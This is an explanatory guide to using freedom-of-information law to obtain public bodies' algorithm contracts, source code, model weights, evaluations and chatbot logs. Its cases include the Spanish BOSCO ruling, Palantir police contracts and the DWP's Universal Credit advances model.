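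Police contracts have been harder to obtain. Leicestershire Police signed a deal worth more than £800,000 with Palantir in 2024 for an "intelligence and investigation platform". *UK police forces dodge questions on Palantir* (Colbert, 2025) reported that the force later removed details it had published about the deal, and that three quarters of British forces refused to say whether they had a contract with the company.

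Leicestershire Police cited national security, law enforcement and commercial interests when it refused a request about Palantir. In *Chief Constable Leicestershire Police* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepted the law enforcement and commercial grounds for most of the material, but found that none of the three grounds covered most of the contract itself. In January 2026 it ordered the force to release the contract with limited redactions. The force also called a request for a redacted copy vexatious, but the ICO rejected that argument in April and again ordered disclosure.

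The Canary, citing the *Leicester Gazette*, reported that most of the disclosed text was definitions of contract terms. But the contract confirmed that the force had deployed Foundry, the Palantir product on which the NHS platform is also based, and that the force could extend the one-year deal four times. A product name is a modest result for so much effort, but requesters can use it to ask other forces about Foundry specifically.

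The Brennan Center for Justice, a research group at New York University, asked the New York Police Department for records on predictive policing. The department refused, citing suppliers' trade secrets among other grounds. In December 2017 a state judge ordered it to release records, including correspondence with suppliers. The disclosures showed that the department had tried software from three companies before building its own.

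Waltham Forest council in London withheld all its correspondence about AnyVision, a facial recognition company, on commercial grounds. The regulator decided in *London Borough of Waltham Forest (Local Government)* that the council could withhold only some of it on those grounds.

### The suppliers' case and the replies

Suppliers' fear of competitors is reasonable. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* notes that businesses make the overwhelming majority of requests under the US Act, and anything released to a journalist is also available to a rival. In the *Argus Leader* trial, witnesses explained that disclosure could hurt shops because retailers pay to estimate competitors' sales when choosing new locations, and the government's data would have given them the real figures for free. A company that has spent years developing a fraud model could likewise lose its advantage if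 a competitor obtained the code through a request.

The Supreme Court added that promises of privacy encourage companies to cooperate with government programs and supply useful information. That argument is stronger for data that companies volunteer than for contract terms, because a company that wants public money already has a reason to provide what the buyer requires. Few would abandon a large contract because the public might see the price.

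Suppliers also claim confidentiality for information that isn't secret. After a chemical spill in West Virginia, a private water company gave campaigners a document in which it had blacked out the public utilities commission's toll-free number and marked it "Highly Sensitive Confidential Information". A federal judge in California complained in 2019 that companies often try to seal standard or even publicly available material. Requesters have to pay to challenge excessive redactions, which cost the company little to make.

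A more fundamental reply is that a rule for deciding people's rights is not an ordinary trade secret, because people need to know the rule to contest a decision about, for example, their benefits. Bloch-Wehba found that American courts had repeatedly required ascertainable public standards when people challenged automated decisions on health care, education or welfare. On this view, the council cannot keep its reasons for investigating a tenant secret just because a company supplied the system.

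But the argument may not lead to publication. Teachers in Houston challenged a school district that used a company's secret algorithm to rate their performance. In 2017 a federal judge found that they could not adequately check their scores, but reasoned that the proper remedy for an unfair secret algorithm would be to stop using it and leave the company's trade secrets intact. That might satisfy a claimant, but a journalist who wants to know how the algorithm treated past claimants would still have nothing to examine.

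British authorities have also withheld statistical rules that affected the public. After a problem with an entrance exam for selective schools in 2019, a group of grammar schools and its test supplier agreed on what they called a "statistics-based solution". They publicly defended it as fair to all the children, but this general assurance did not let parents check whether the adjustment had affected their child. The schools refused most of a request from a Mr Coombs, citing sections 41 and 43. The regulator supported the refusal, and the dispute reached the Upper Tribunal.

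### Disclosure clauses in contracts

A buyer can avoid many of these disputes by agreeing on disclosure terms before it signs the contract. The Knight Institute essay proposes that governments consider a bidder's openness alongside its price, and make data sharing a condition of the contract. The council could require its supplier to report error rates every six months and to agree that anyone may see them. The supplier would then struggle to claim that it had provided the figures in confidence, though it could still ask the council to protect its code.

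American governments sometimes promise suppliers in contracts that they will not treat an algorithmic tool as an ordinary public record. Such a promise cannot create an exemption by itself, but under *Argus Leader* an assurance of privacy helps information qualify as confidential. Federal officials who give one too readily therefore limit what requesters can later obtain.

Standard British government contracts have long required suppliers to help with FOI requests and left the final decision on disclosure to the authority. These clauses are useful once a request arrives, but they do not require suppliers to test their models or record the results. Clauses written for AI go further. Amsterdam drew up standard terms that require suppliers to explain how an algorithmic system works and to allow audits. These terms became the basis for European model clauses, published in 2023 and revised in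 2025. The European clauses are voluntary, and they mainly give information to the buyer, who may still have to decide whether to release it to the public.

There is little evidence on how many contracts include such clauses or whether suppliers comply with them. Ownership clauses are easier to find. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says that the health service owns the intellectual property in material it commissions for its data platform, while Palantir keeps the rights in its Foundry software. That should weaken any claim by Palantir that the NHS's own data model is a Palantir trade secret, but the clause does not require anyone to publish the model.

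Experience with a simpler duty suggests that clauses will achieve little unless someone enforces them. The Procurement Act 2023 requires British public bodies to publish large contracts, generally those worth more than £5 million, within 90 days or say why they are withholding them. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) cites research by Transparency International which found that three in ten contracts signed under the Act were still unpublished in October 2026. The Ministry of Defence had missed the deadline for its £240 million deal with Palantir by more than six months. Its notice offered a redacted copy on request, which the Act does not allow for, and an official later blamed an "admin error".

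Requesters can help enforce a contract's reporting and testing clauses by asking for the documents the supplier should have produced under them. If the supplier never delivered those documents, the council has failed to enforce its own contract and cannot blame commercial confidentiality for that.

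## Asking for source code and model weights

A company that sells a fraud model can argue that rivals would copy its code, but a ministry that writes its own program has no sales to protect and needs other reasons for secrecy. In either case, a request for code or weights raises four questions: whether the material is a record, whether the public body holds it, whether an exemption applies, and whether a reader would learn anything from it. A Spanish dispute over a program called BOSCO raised all four and took seven years to reach a final judgment.

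### Civio's request for BOSCO

Spain gives vulnerable households an electricity discount called the *bono social*. A household applies to an electricity company, which enters the applicant's details into BOSCO, a program provided by the ministry for ecological transition. BOSCO returns one of three results: the applicant qualifies, the applicant does not qualify, or the check could not be completed. It gives a reason only in the last case.

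Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public bodies, heard from rejected applicants who seemed to qualify. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), describes one of them, a widowed pensioner who was entitled to the discount even if her income exceeded the usual limit, but whom BOSCO rejected. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount. Civio blamed the complicated application process and the lack of explanations as well as the software, so the gap does not measure BOSCO's error rate.

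On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, the source code then in use, and any other document explaining how the program worked. The ministry did not answer, which Spanish law treats as a refusal, and Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance.

The ministry then argued that source code was not public information, because the transparency law covers "contents or documents" and a program is neither. It also claimed that disclosure would endanger security and personal data, and that outsiders could use the code to copy a program the state owned. In February 2019 the Council rejected the security claim because the ministry had barely justified it. The Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property rights.

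The ministry handed over two documents, which Civio has published on its page *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. One is a functional analysis, describing what BOSCO does and how. The other is a set of test cases, listing situations an applicant might be in and how the program should respond to each.

Civio sued for the code and lost twice, in December 2021 and April 2024. By the second ruling, the government had stronger evidence of the security risks. An official in charge of information technology reported that attackers could study the code for a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw the defenders do not yet know about. The official said they might use it to find out which applicants were disabled or had suffered gender violence, break into other government databases, or mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the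 source code* (2024) singled out the cryptocurrency claim. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any program more severe.

The lower courts also doubted that anyone needed the code. A rejected applicant could challenge the rejection itself, and the first court thought the two released documents already showed how BOSCO worked.

### What the Supreme Court decided

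Spain's Supreme Court reversed these rulings on 11 September 2025. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO and that the intellectual property exemption could apply. But Spanish law requires officials to weigh the harm from disclosure against the interest in access, and here the harm was small. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. The state had created BOSCO because electricity regulations required it, and was not competing in a market.

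The judges added that the ministry could reduce the risk of misuse by attaching conditions. As examples, they said it could forbid Civio to distribute the code or use it for other purposes, or require Civio to keep the code confidential. A confidentiality condition would let Civio check the program but might stop it from publishing the lines that contained an error. The court's order did not impose any conditions.

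The Supreme Court could not reopen the finding that disclosure creates some security risk, but it rejected the lower courts' conclusion that this risk was enough to withhold the code. If revealing code makes every program more vulnerable, that reasoning would exempt all source code, although the legislature had required case-by-case balancing. BOSCO's code contained no applicants' data, and the government had not described the specific risks in enough detail.

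The court also said that outside scrutiny can expose flaws and encourage officials to write safer software. It treated this benefit as hypothetical, like the risk the government had raised. The effect of publication on a program's safety depends on whether people who find flaws report them before others exploit them. The judges had one practical example, Spain's contact-tracing app Radar COVID, whose code the government had published despite the sensitivity of health data.

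The case for access was stronger because BOSCO decided automatically who qualified for a social benefit and gave no reasons for rejections. One programming error could also affect thousands of people, and no independent authority was checking such programs. The court concluded that a functional description was not enough because Civio needed the code to check exactly whether BOSCO followed the law.

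A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose the law gives a discount to anyone earning up to €15,000, and to widowed pensioners whatever their income. The specification states both rules correctly, but the program applies them in this order:

1. If income exceeds €15,000, reject the application and stop.
2. If the applicant is a widowed pensioner, accept the application.
3. Otherwise, accept the application.

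A widowed pensioner with €16,000 never reaches the second step. Anyone who reads the code carefully can see the mistake, but the test cases would reveal it only if they included someone like her. Civio had already found errors in BOSCO that affected widows and large families without having the code. It wanted the code to find out whether there were others.

### How far the ruling goes

The court said that automated decisions call for transparency, especially when they concern social rights, and that transparency may require access to source code "en ocasiones" (on some occasions). A Spanish agency can therefore still argue that its program is different. Campaigners have read the judgment more broadly, and Civio wrote that it applies to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens.

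Later cases would be easiest to distinguish from this one on ownership. The court gave little weight to copyright because BOSCO belonged to the state, so a company that had developed a program at its own expense would have a stronger objection. The requester's identity might also matter, since the judges described Civio as a social watchdog and took its purpose into account, although Spanish law does not require requesters to give a reason. A software company seeking a competitor's code could expect less sympathy.

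BOSCO also applies fixed rules, which an expert can compare with the regulations line by line. Nobody can check a trained fraud model this way, because no regulation specifies how many points a change of address should add to a claimant's score. The court ordered the release of code that translated legal rules into instructions, but did not decide what a requester needs in order to check a system that derived its rules from past cases.

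Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the ruling, has since argued in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* that the BOSCO doctrine applies directly to machine learning. He acknowledged that even someone with the code would struggle to explain why a deep-learning system made a particular decision. In his view, this makes transparency more urgent, and authorities should not use such systems to decide people's rights without an effective way to explain the results.

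Quintana Carretero also wrote that access to code is neither the only nor the best form of transparency, because most citizens cannot understand code and a duty to publish it could deter good suppliers. He suggested that AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, could check public systems instead. That would weaken future requests somewhat, because one reason the court gave Civio access was the lack of an independent supervisor. These are one judge's views in a provisional paper and do not bind anyone.

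Some Spanish legal scholars want to go further than the court did. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that public algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations, because they settle in advance how officials will decide. Governments publish regulations without waiting for a request, and Spanish copyright law does not protect them. The Supreme Court did not accept this comparison for BOSCO. It treated the program as copyrighted but found that the public interest outweighed the copyright.

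### Whether Civio received the code

At the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment in its favour, Civio still had not received BOSCO's source code, and it made enforcing the ruling one of its goals for 2026. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights litigation, announced a €25,000 grant for Civio to test the precedent. In *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, Vink (2026) explained that Civio would file new requests, including for algorithms used in social security and public employment services, and record the arguments agencies used to resist them. Vink did not mention Civio receiving BOSCO's code.

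Source code might not be usable even after a government releases it. Civio asked in 2018 for the version then in use, and the ministry may have changed BOSCO several times since. A program can also depend on other files, such as tables of income limits, that a reader needs in order to tell how it treats a given applicant. A requester should therefore ask for the current version and earlier ones with their dates, the configuration files, and any instructions for running the program. Asking for invented test data also helps, because an outsider can use it to run the code without seeing anyone's personal information.

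Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* offers a full English translation of the court's ruling. Foreign courts do not have to follow the ruling, but requesters in other countries can use it to answer the claim that releasing any source code is too dangerous.

### Source code in other countries

The Spanish ministry's first argument, that a program is not information, also failed in Sweden. The town of Trelleborg used software to automate decisions on social assistance. When the journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the source code, the municipality refused, citing business secrecy. An administrative court of appeal ruled that the code was an official document covered by Sweden's principle of public access. Like BOSCO, the Trelleborg software applied fixed rules, so the ruling offers little guidance on trained models.

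In January 2015, France's commission on access to administrative documents (CADA) advised that the source code of the state's income tax calculator was an administrative document, and the Paris administrative court agreed in 2016. Later that year, the Digital Republic Law added source code to the statutory list of such documents. French requesters therefore no longer have to argue that code is a record, but officials can still withhold it for reasons such as the security of government computer systems.

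Other French laws can restrict access. A student union asked the University of the Antilles for the algorithm and code it used to rank applicants. In 2019 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled for the university because education law gave only the applicants a right to information about how the university had assessed them. In 2020 the Constitutional Council required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round, but not their code.

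In decision T-067 of 2025, Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the release of the source code of CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 app. The authorities had refused Juan Carlos Upegui's request for the code, and the court found that they had violated his right of access to public information. Both this court and the Spanish one required the authorities to justify secrecy for the particular program. CoronApp, however, was a public health app and did not decide who would receive a benefit.

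European requesters do not always win. FSFE reports that a Dutch volunteer, Jos van den Oever, asked for the code of Debat Direct, an app for watching parliamentary debates, and lost in court. The public interest in that code was probably weaker than in BOSCO's, because a video app is not used to decide anyone's rights.

American law is less favourable to requesters. The US Act covers information an agency maintains in any format, but it does not specify whether software counts. In 1993 a federal judge in Washington treated programs written for a government health study as records because they were closely tailored to the study's data. In 1998 a federal judge in California decided that videoconferencing software developed at a government laboratory was not an agency record, partly because it revealed nothing about how the Department of Energy made decisions. A program that selects people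 for fraud investigations is closer to the health study programs, since its code contains the criteria the agency applies.

Some state laws exclude software explicitly:

| State | Rule on software |
|---|---|
| Michigan | The definition of a public record excludes computer software |
| California | Software developed by a state or local agency is not itself a public record |
| Washington | An agency may withhold source code it obtained in the past five years if disclosure would produce private gain and public loss |
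| Illinois | The statute lists software and source listings among exempt technical information |

Matt Chapman asked Chicago for the names of the tables and columns in its parking ticket database. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that these were "file layouts", which the state's statute lists as exempt, so the city did not have to prove that disclosure would endanger the system. The same list includes software and source listings. The Spanish court rejected a similar automatic exemption for security, but the Illinois legislature had written its exemption into the law.

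A requester in one of these states should ask for documents that describe the program, such as a manual or the list of criteria. Michigan's exclusion of software does not by itself exclude a memo explaining why officials chose a threshold. Getting such documents is harder in Illinois, because its list of exempt technical information also includes user guides.

### Weights as records

None of these courts decided whether model weights are records. In Britain they probably are when an authority holds the file, because the UK Act covers information recorded in any form and weights are recorded numbers. In American states that exclude software, this may depend on whether a court regards weights as part of a program or as data that a program uses.

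In 2013 California's Supreme Court held that Orange County's digital map data on land parcels was not software and had to be released on the usual terms. The county had refused to release the map in an ordinary electronic format, arguing that the state's exclusion for mapping software covered it. A requester could plausibly argue that weights are also data, because a separate program reads them to calculate a score. An agency could reply, also plausibly, that the program cannot score anyone without its weights, whereas mapping software still works with a different map.

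Some public bodies have released weights without such a ruling, although these releases do not establish a right to them. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code for two retired versions of the model that France's family benefits fund used to select claimants for checks. The code included the weights because the model was a relatively simple statistical formula. Rotterdam gave journalists the file of its welfare fraud model.

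Whether an agency has the weights depends on how it uses the model. The table shows three ways the council in the earlier example might run a model.

| Model | Where the weights are | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| A small risk model on the council's own server | The council has the file | The weights, with the code and settings needed to interpret them |
| An open-weight language model that staff downloaded | The council has a copy, and the developer has published the original | The exact name and version, and any changes the council made |
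| A commercial language model reached over the internet | Only on the provider's or its hosting company's computers | The contract, the version used, and the council's own instructions and settings |

The small risk model is the best one to request, because the council has the file even if someone else owns the rights to it. If the supplier runs the model on its own server, the requester has to show that the supplier keeps the weights on the council's behalf, and the contract may establish whether the supplier does so.

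Requesting an unmodified open-weight model would be pointless. The UK Act exempts information that the requester can reasonably obtain elsewhere, and the file may be enormous. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Asking for the version is more useful, because an outsider can then download the same model.

The council may also have trained the downloaded model further on its own claim files, a process called fine-tuning. If so, the changed weights are not public. Staff often store the changes in a separate, much smaller file, which the requester can ask for by itself. That file might be the only record of how the council's past cases changed the model.

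With a commercial model, the provider keeps the weights for its own business, so "not held" would normally be a correct answer. If the provider stores a version fine-tuned for the council, the requester can argue that the provider holds those changes on the council's behalf, though the contract may give the council no way to obtain a copy.

### Objections to releasing weights

Weights can reveal personal data in ways that source code usually does not, though the risk depends on the type of model. A dozen numbers summarising 60,000 housing benefit claims reveal almost nothing about any one claimant. But a model made of decision trees may divide the claims into ever smaller groups until one branch describes a single person, such as a 43-year-old with five children who moved twice in a year. If the file also records one confirmed fraud in that branch, a neighbour might recognise the claimant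 and learn of the fraud.

Some models store training examples in the model file, and language models can memorise passages of text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages that GPT-2, an early language model, had memorised from its training data, including some with names and phone numbers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to consider how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

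The privacy risk does not justify withholding every model. The council could test whether outsiders can recover claimants' details, remove branches based on very few people, or let a researcher examine the file on a secure computer. Removing branches changes the model, so the council should explain what it removed. A requester refused on privacy grounds can ask what type of model it is and whether anyone has tested it for leaks.

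The security objection also differs from the one in BOSCO, where the Spanish government feared that attackers would find a flaw in the code and break into its databases. A dishonest claimant who had a fraud model's weights, and enough code to run it, could try thousands of invented claims at home until one scored below the threshold. This would not require breaking into any system, and the council would not see the attempts.

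Releasing a retired model reduces this risk, since people cannot be sure that the same tricks will work on its replacement. The French benefits fund released old versions of its model but kept the current one secret. But the public then learns how the system treated people years ago, and it may be too late for those people to appeal. An old version is also a poor guide to the current one if the agency has since retrained the model on new cases or changed its inputs.

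Suppliers can raise the same commercial objections to releasing weights as to releasing code, and may add that their licence forbids the council to share them. In Britain, a licence alone cannot put a record outside the scope of freedom of information law. The commercial objection is weaker for a model that the council's staff trained on its own records. As with BOSCO, a public body that did not intend to sell its software would struggle to explain what it could lose.

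### What weights reveal

Weights mean little without the settings that go with them. Suppose the council's model is a simple formula and its file contains the line "x7: −0.6". A reader cannot tell what x7 is or whether −0.6 is a large effect.

The code explains that x7 is the number of months a tenant has lived at their current address, which the program rescales before using it. It subtracts the average, 48 months, and divides by 30. For a tenant who moved in three months ago, the calculation is:

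(3 − 48) / 30 = −1.5

−0.6 × −1.5 = 0.9

This model is a logistic regression, so adding 0.9 multiplies the estimated odds of fraud by about 2.5. If the tenant would have scored 50 after an average stay, meaning an estimated 50% chance of fraud, the recent move raises the score to 71. The council investigates claims that score above 70, so the move alone would cause it to investigate this one.

To work this out, the reader needed the weight, the meaning of the variable, the two rescaling figures and the threshold. If any of these is missing, the council can release a genuine file from which the public learns almost nothing. A useful request therefore covers the weights, a list of the inputs and their units, the code that prepares the data, the threshold, and the dates each version was in use.

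The weights still don't show whether the model is right to flag people who have moved. It may flag them only because of whom investigators chose to check in the past, so a reader also needs the description of the training data.

Reading the weights of a language model is even less informative, because the model has billions of them and none is labelled "months at address". Its behaviour also depends on the written instructions and settings the council gives it. A researcher who has the weights, instructions and settings can run the model on invented claims that differ in only one detail, such as a recent move, and see whether the answers change.

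## Asking for evaluations, impact assessments and logs of use

A page of test results can show how often a model is wrong and which people it is wrong about. An expert might need weeks with the code and weights to work that out, and might still fail without data on real cases. Evaluations and impact assessments also show which faults officials knew about, and logs show what happened to the people the system assessed.

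Official summaries are a poor substitute for these records. The DWP told parliament that a fairness analysis of its model for Universal Credit advances did "not present any immediate concerns". It did not publish the results, as Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* pointed out. The department later released the analysis under FOI law. Staff had found statistically significant differences between groups for every characteristic they tested.

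### What each record contains

| Record | Usual contents | Common omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | The personal data in the system, its sources and recipients, and the risks to the people concerned | Error rates |
| Equality analysis | Differences in how the system treats groups, such as age groups | Groups on which the office has too little data |
| Validation report | Accuracy on past cases that the developer kept out of training | What happens once staff act on the results |
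| Pilot review | How many live cases the system flagged, and what staff decided | Mistakes among cases that the system did not flag |

Offices use different titles for these documents, so a request should also describe their contents. Law Street Media's *FOIA Requesters Probe Trump Administration AI Moves* quotes a good example from 2025, in which a journalist at Arizona State University asked NASA for "audits or assessments" of its AI models. She listed subjects, including bias, effectiveness and privacy, and asked for work by outside groups as well as by NASA.

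The last omission in the table matters because a model can miss fraudulent claims as well as flag honest ones. Suppose the council in the earlier example pilots its fraud model on 2,000 claims. The model flags 100, of which 25 are fraudulent. Staff also check a random 200 of the other 1,900 claims and find four frauds, or 2 percent, which suggests that the model missed about 38 in total. It therefore caught only 25 of about 63 frauds, or about 40 percent. If staff check no unflagged claims, the pilot review can't include this figure.

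Data protection assessments describe a system's design in more detail than their name suggests. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch asked the DWP for five of them, and later lost his case at the First-tier Tribunal. The department said they described the data attributes, the techniques, how staff interpret a model, and the controls on its risks. The panel thought much of this did not belong in the assessments, and that the DWP had confused risks to claimants' data with risks to its own systems. During the hearing, the department separated the two and released more about the risks to claimants. A requester can save time by asking specifically for the risks to claimants and leaving out cyber security.

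The titles of these assessments may not show what they cover. Number 1300 covers the advances model, but the project name on the DWP form is "RTG Programme - Cross Cutting Services". Someone who searched a list of titles for "fraud" or "advances" would miss it. The DWP also removed the documents embedded in the assessments because it considered them outside Hurfurt's request, so it is worth asking for attachments explicitly.

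### The DWP's fairness analyses

The advances model flags requests for early benefit payments that it rates as high risk, and a caseworker then decides whether to pay. The DWP released its 11-page fairness analysis of February 2024 with redactions. Computer Weekly reported that staff had examined age, disability, marital status and nationality, but not race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. The public learned that the model treated groups differently, but the redactions hid which age groups it was more likely to target wrongly, how its treatment of nationalities differed, and whether disabled people did better or worse than others.

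The DWP made these redactions to prevent people from gaming the model. Applicants can't change their real age, but a fraudster with several stolen identities could pick one that the model is less likely to flag.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) later published much of this information itself. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had concluded that the DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine ...", and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. The figures below come from the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) and cover April 2024 to March 2025. A figure of 2 would mean the event was twice as likely in the group as in the comparison group.

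| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral to a caseworker | Likelihood that the caseworker rejected a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
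| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model was also 49 times as likely to refer people aged 66 and over, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

The DWP considers a difference a good sign if both figures are above 1 or both are below 1, because the model then refers more people from groups in which caseworkers find more fraud. On that basis it approved the results for couples and people with an illness. It decided to retrain the model to reduce the disparities for age and nationality, but to keep using it in the meantime.

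The DWP's rule can hide a problem, as an example with invented base rates shows. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from each comparison group, and caseworkers reject half of those 100 as fraudulent. They approve the other 50, so those applicants went through an unnecessary check. For the other groups, the DWP's ratios give:

| Group | Referrals per 10,000 requests | Rejected | Approved after an unnecessary check |
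|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Non-UK nationals | 227 | 110 | 117 |
| Aged 55–65 | 280 | 81 | 199 |
| Couples | 83 | 10 | 73 |

Couples may face more unnecessary checks than single people here, even though the model refers them less often and the DWP counted their result as good. This happens only if caseworkers reject more than about a fifth of the single people's requests that the model refers. For non-UK nationals and people aged 55 to 65, the imbalance exists whatever the real rates are. The harm to each person is usually small, since the DWP found that a check typically delayed an approved payment by one day.

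The DWP published only ratios, so nobody outside the department can replace the invented rates with real ones. Its top official told MPs that there were about 7,000 rejections in total, but didn't give the number of approvals (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). A requester could ask for the number of referrals and rejections in each group. The DWP needed those numbers to calculate its ratios, so it can't easily claim that it doesn't hold them.

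The department also reported that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, which it described as a mix of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, so the model could appear more than twice as effective only by chance. The DWP may have weighted the sample, or "equal proportions" may mean that it drew the same fraction of each group. The validation report would probably show how the department calculated the figure.

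Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the DWP tested in 2025. It did not test others because fewer than the required 70 percent of people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. The department warned that its other figures could not stand in for race, disability or marriage. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* nonetheless treats them as proxies for those characteristics. The department's caution is justified, since non-UK nationals belong to many ethnic groups, but it also means that nobody has shown that the model treats racial groups fairly.

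Requests have since produced more analyses. Those that Big Brother Watch obtained for the DWP's pilot models also showed disparities. But the group reported that the department had begun withholding details it used to release, and considered even the programming languages too sensitive. In its official register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP withholds the model's name and version under section 31 of the UK Act, the law enforcement exemption. Without the version, an outsider can't tell whether a fairness analysis describes the model now in use.

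Another watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked at confidential data and closed its inquiry without action. The IMA wrote in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. That is compatible with the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, because the risk factors the model does use may be more common among them. The public can't check how well the IMA examined that possibility.

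In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the results were by protected characteristic. The DWP answered that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The advances model refers payment requests to caseworkers, so the wording of the question let the department leave out even the ratios it had already published. The same wording could exclude a model the DWP was testing a month later to choose Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

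### Exemptions for internal deliberation

Officials may also withhold an evaluation because it formed part of their internal discussions. Laws protect such discussions so that staff can give frank advice before a decision without worrying about press coverage.

In the United States, Exemption 5 covers memos within or between agencies that an opponent could not normally obtain in a lawsuit. For evaluations, the relevant part is usually the "deliberative process privilege", which protects records that staff wrote before a decision and that contributed to it. In 2021 the US Supreme Court applied the privilege to draft opinions by wildlife officials because the officials had not treated them as final, even though the drafts turned out to be their last views on the proposal. The privilege generally does not protect facts unless officials can't separate them from the advice.

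Agencies can apply this exemption broadly. The news site Raw Story asked the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that supports exporters, for records about its use of AI. After nearly ten months, it received 136 pages, 62 of them completely blacked out. The blacked-out pages included an entire "IT Modernization Strategy". If the bank had already adopted the strategy, the privilege should not have protected it. Even if the strategy was still a draft, it probably contained some facts the bank could have released. Raw Story appealed within the agency and was waiting for an answer when it published its account.

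Two exemptions in the UK Act cover this subject, both with a public interest test. Section 35 covers the making of government policy and applies only to central government and the Welsh Government. Once a department has decided on a policy, it can no longer use this exemption for the statistics that informed the decision. Section 36 protects frank advice and discussion in other public bodies, and in departments where section 35 does not apply. Before an authority can use section 36, a senior person named in the Act or authorised by a minister must reasonably believe that disclosure would be likely to cause harm. For statistics, the authority must show that harm is likely rather than rely on that person's opinion.

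The difference between a test result and an opinion can run through a single paragraph. The council's pilot review might include these four sentences:

| Sentence | Type | Likely outcome of a request |
|---|---|---|
| "Of 100 flagged claims, 25 were fraudulent." | Test result | Release |
| "That is too few to justify the cost." | Opinion | Uncertain |
| "We should raise the threshold to 80." | Advice before a decision | Refusal in the US; in the UK, depends on the public interest |
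| "The threshold has been 80 since 1 May." | Fact about a decision | Release |

The status of the second sentence is uncertain because it depends on who wrote it and how managers used it. If they adopted it as their reason for ending the pilot, it became part of the decision. Officials may also argue that choosing which results to include was a judgement. American courts have sometimes accepted this argument for factual summaries, but it is weak for a complete table of results. A requester should therefore ask for "the results, including all tables", and accept the removal of recommendations if necessary. Agencies can raise the same exemptions for tests of unreleased AI models.

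Officials often warn that disclosure will make their colleagues write less. The DWP argued in Hurfurt's case that staff would put less detail into future data protection assessments. The tribunal replied that it would be inappropriate to limit what such documents contain if this undermined legal duties or served to avoid accountability. The law requires an assessment to describe the processing, the risks and the safeguards, so officials can't lawfully leave these out. The DWP's prediction is more plausible for informal emails about a model's faults, because no such requirement applies to them.

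### Officials' chatbot logs

A chatbot log contains the official's questions as well as the answers, so it can show what the official wanted from the software and how they used it. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had said publicly that he talked to ChatGPT. In January 2025 a *New Scientist* journalist requested the full history of his account. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld it, according to its *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). *New Scientist* reported that many of the chats counted as private.

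The second request covered only the prompts Kyle entered as secretary of state and the responses he received. It succeeded in full, and the exchanges are in DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that he asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. The questions were harmless, but their release established that a department could treat a minister's chats as official information. The journalist had been unsure of this because public bodies had previously refused to release search queries.

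Two requests about other ministers produced no new logs. DSIT told one requester that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The Scottish Government replied that it held no logs because its ministers had confirmed they did not use such tools for government business. Both answers may be correct, but the Scottish one relies on what ministers said about themselves. A chat on a personal account still falls under British FOI law if it concerns official business, so a requester can ask whether anyone checked those accounts. DSIT's *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025) shows that the department also withheld its internal emails about the *New Scientist* story.

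Some American cities have released much more. In 2025 the journalist Nate Sanford obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from Everett and Bellingham in Washington State. Staff had used the chatbot for emails to residents, letters from the mayor and policy documents. Readers could see how much of an apparently personal reply the chatbot had written, which they could not have learned from the final letter alone.

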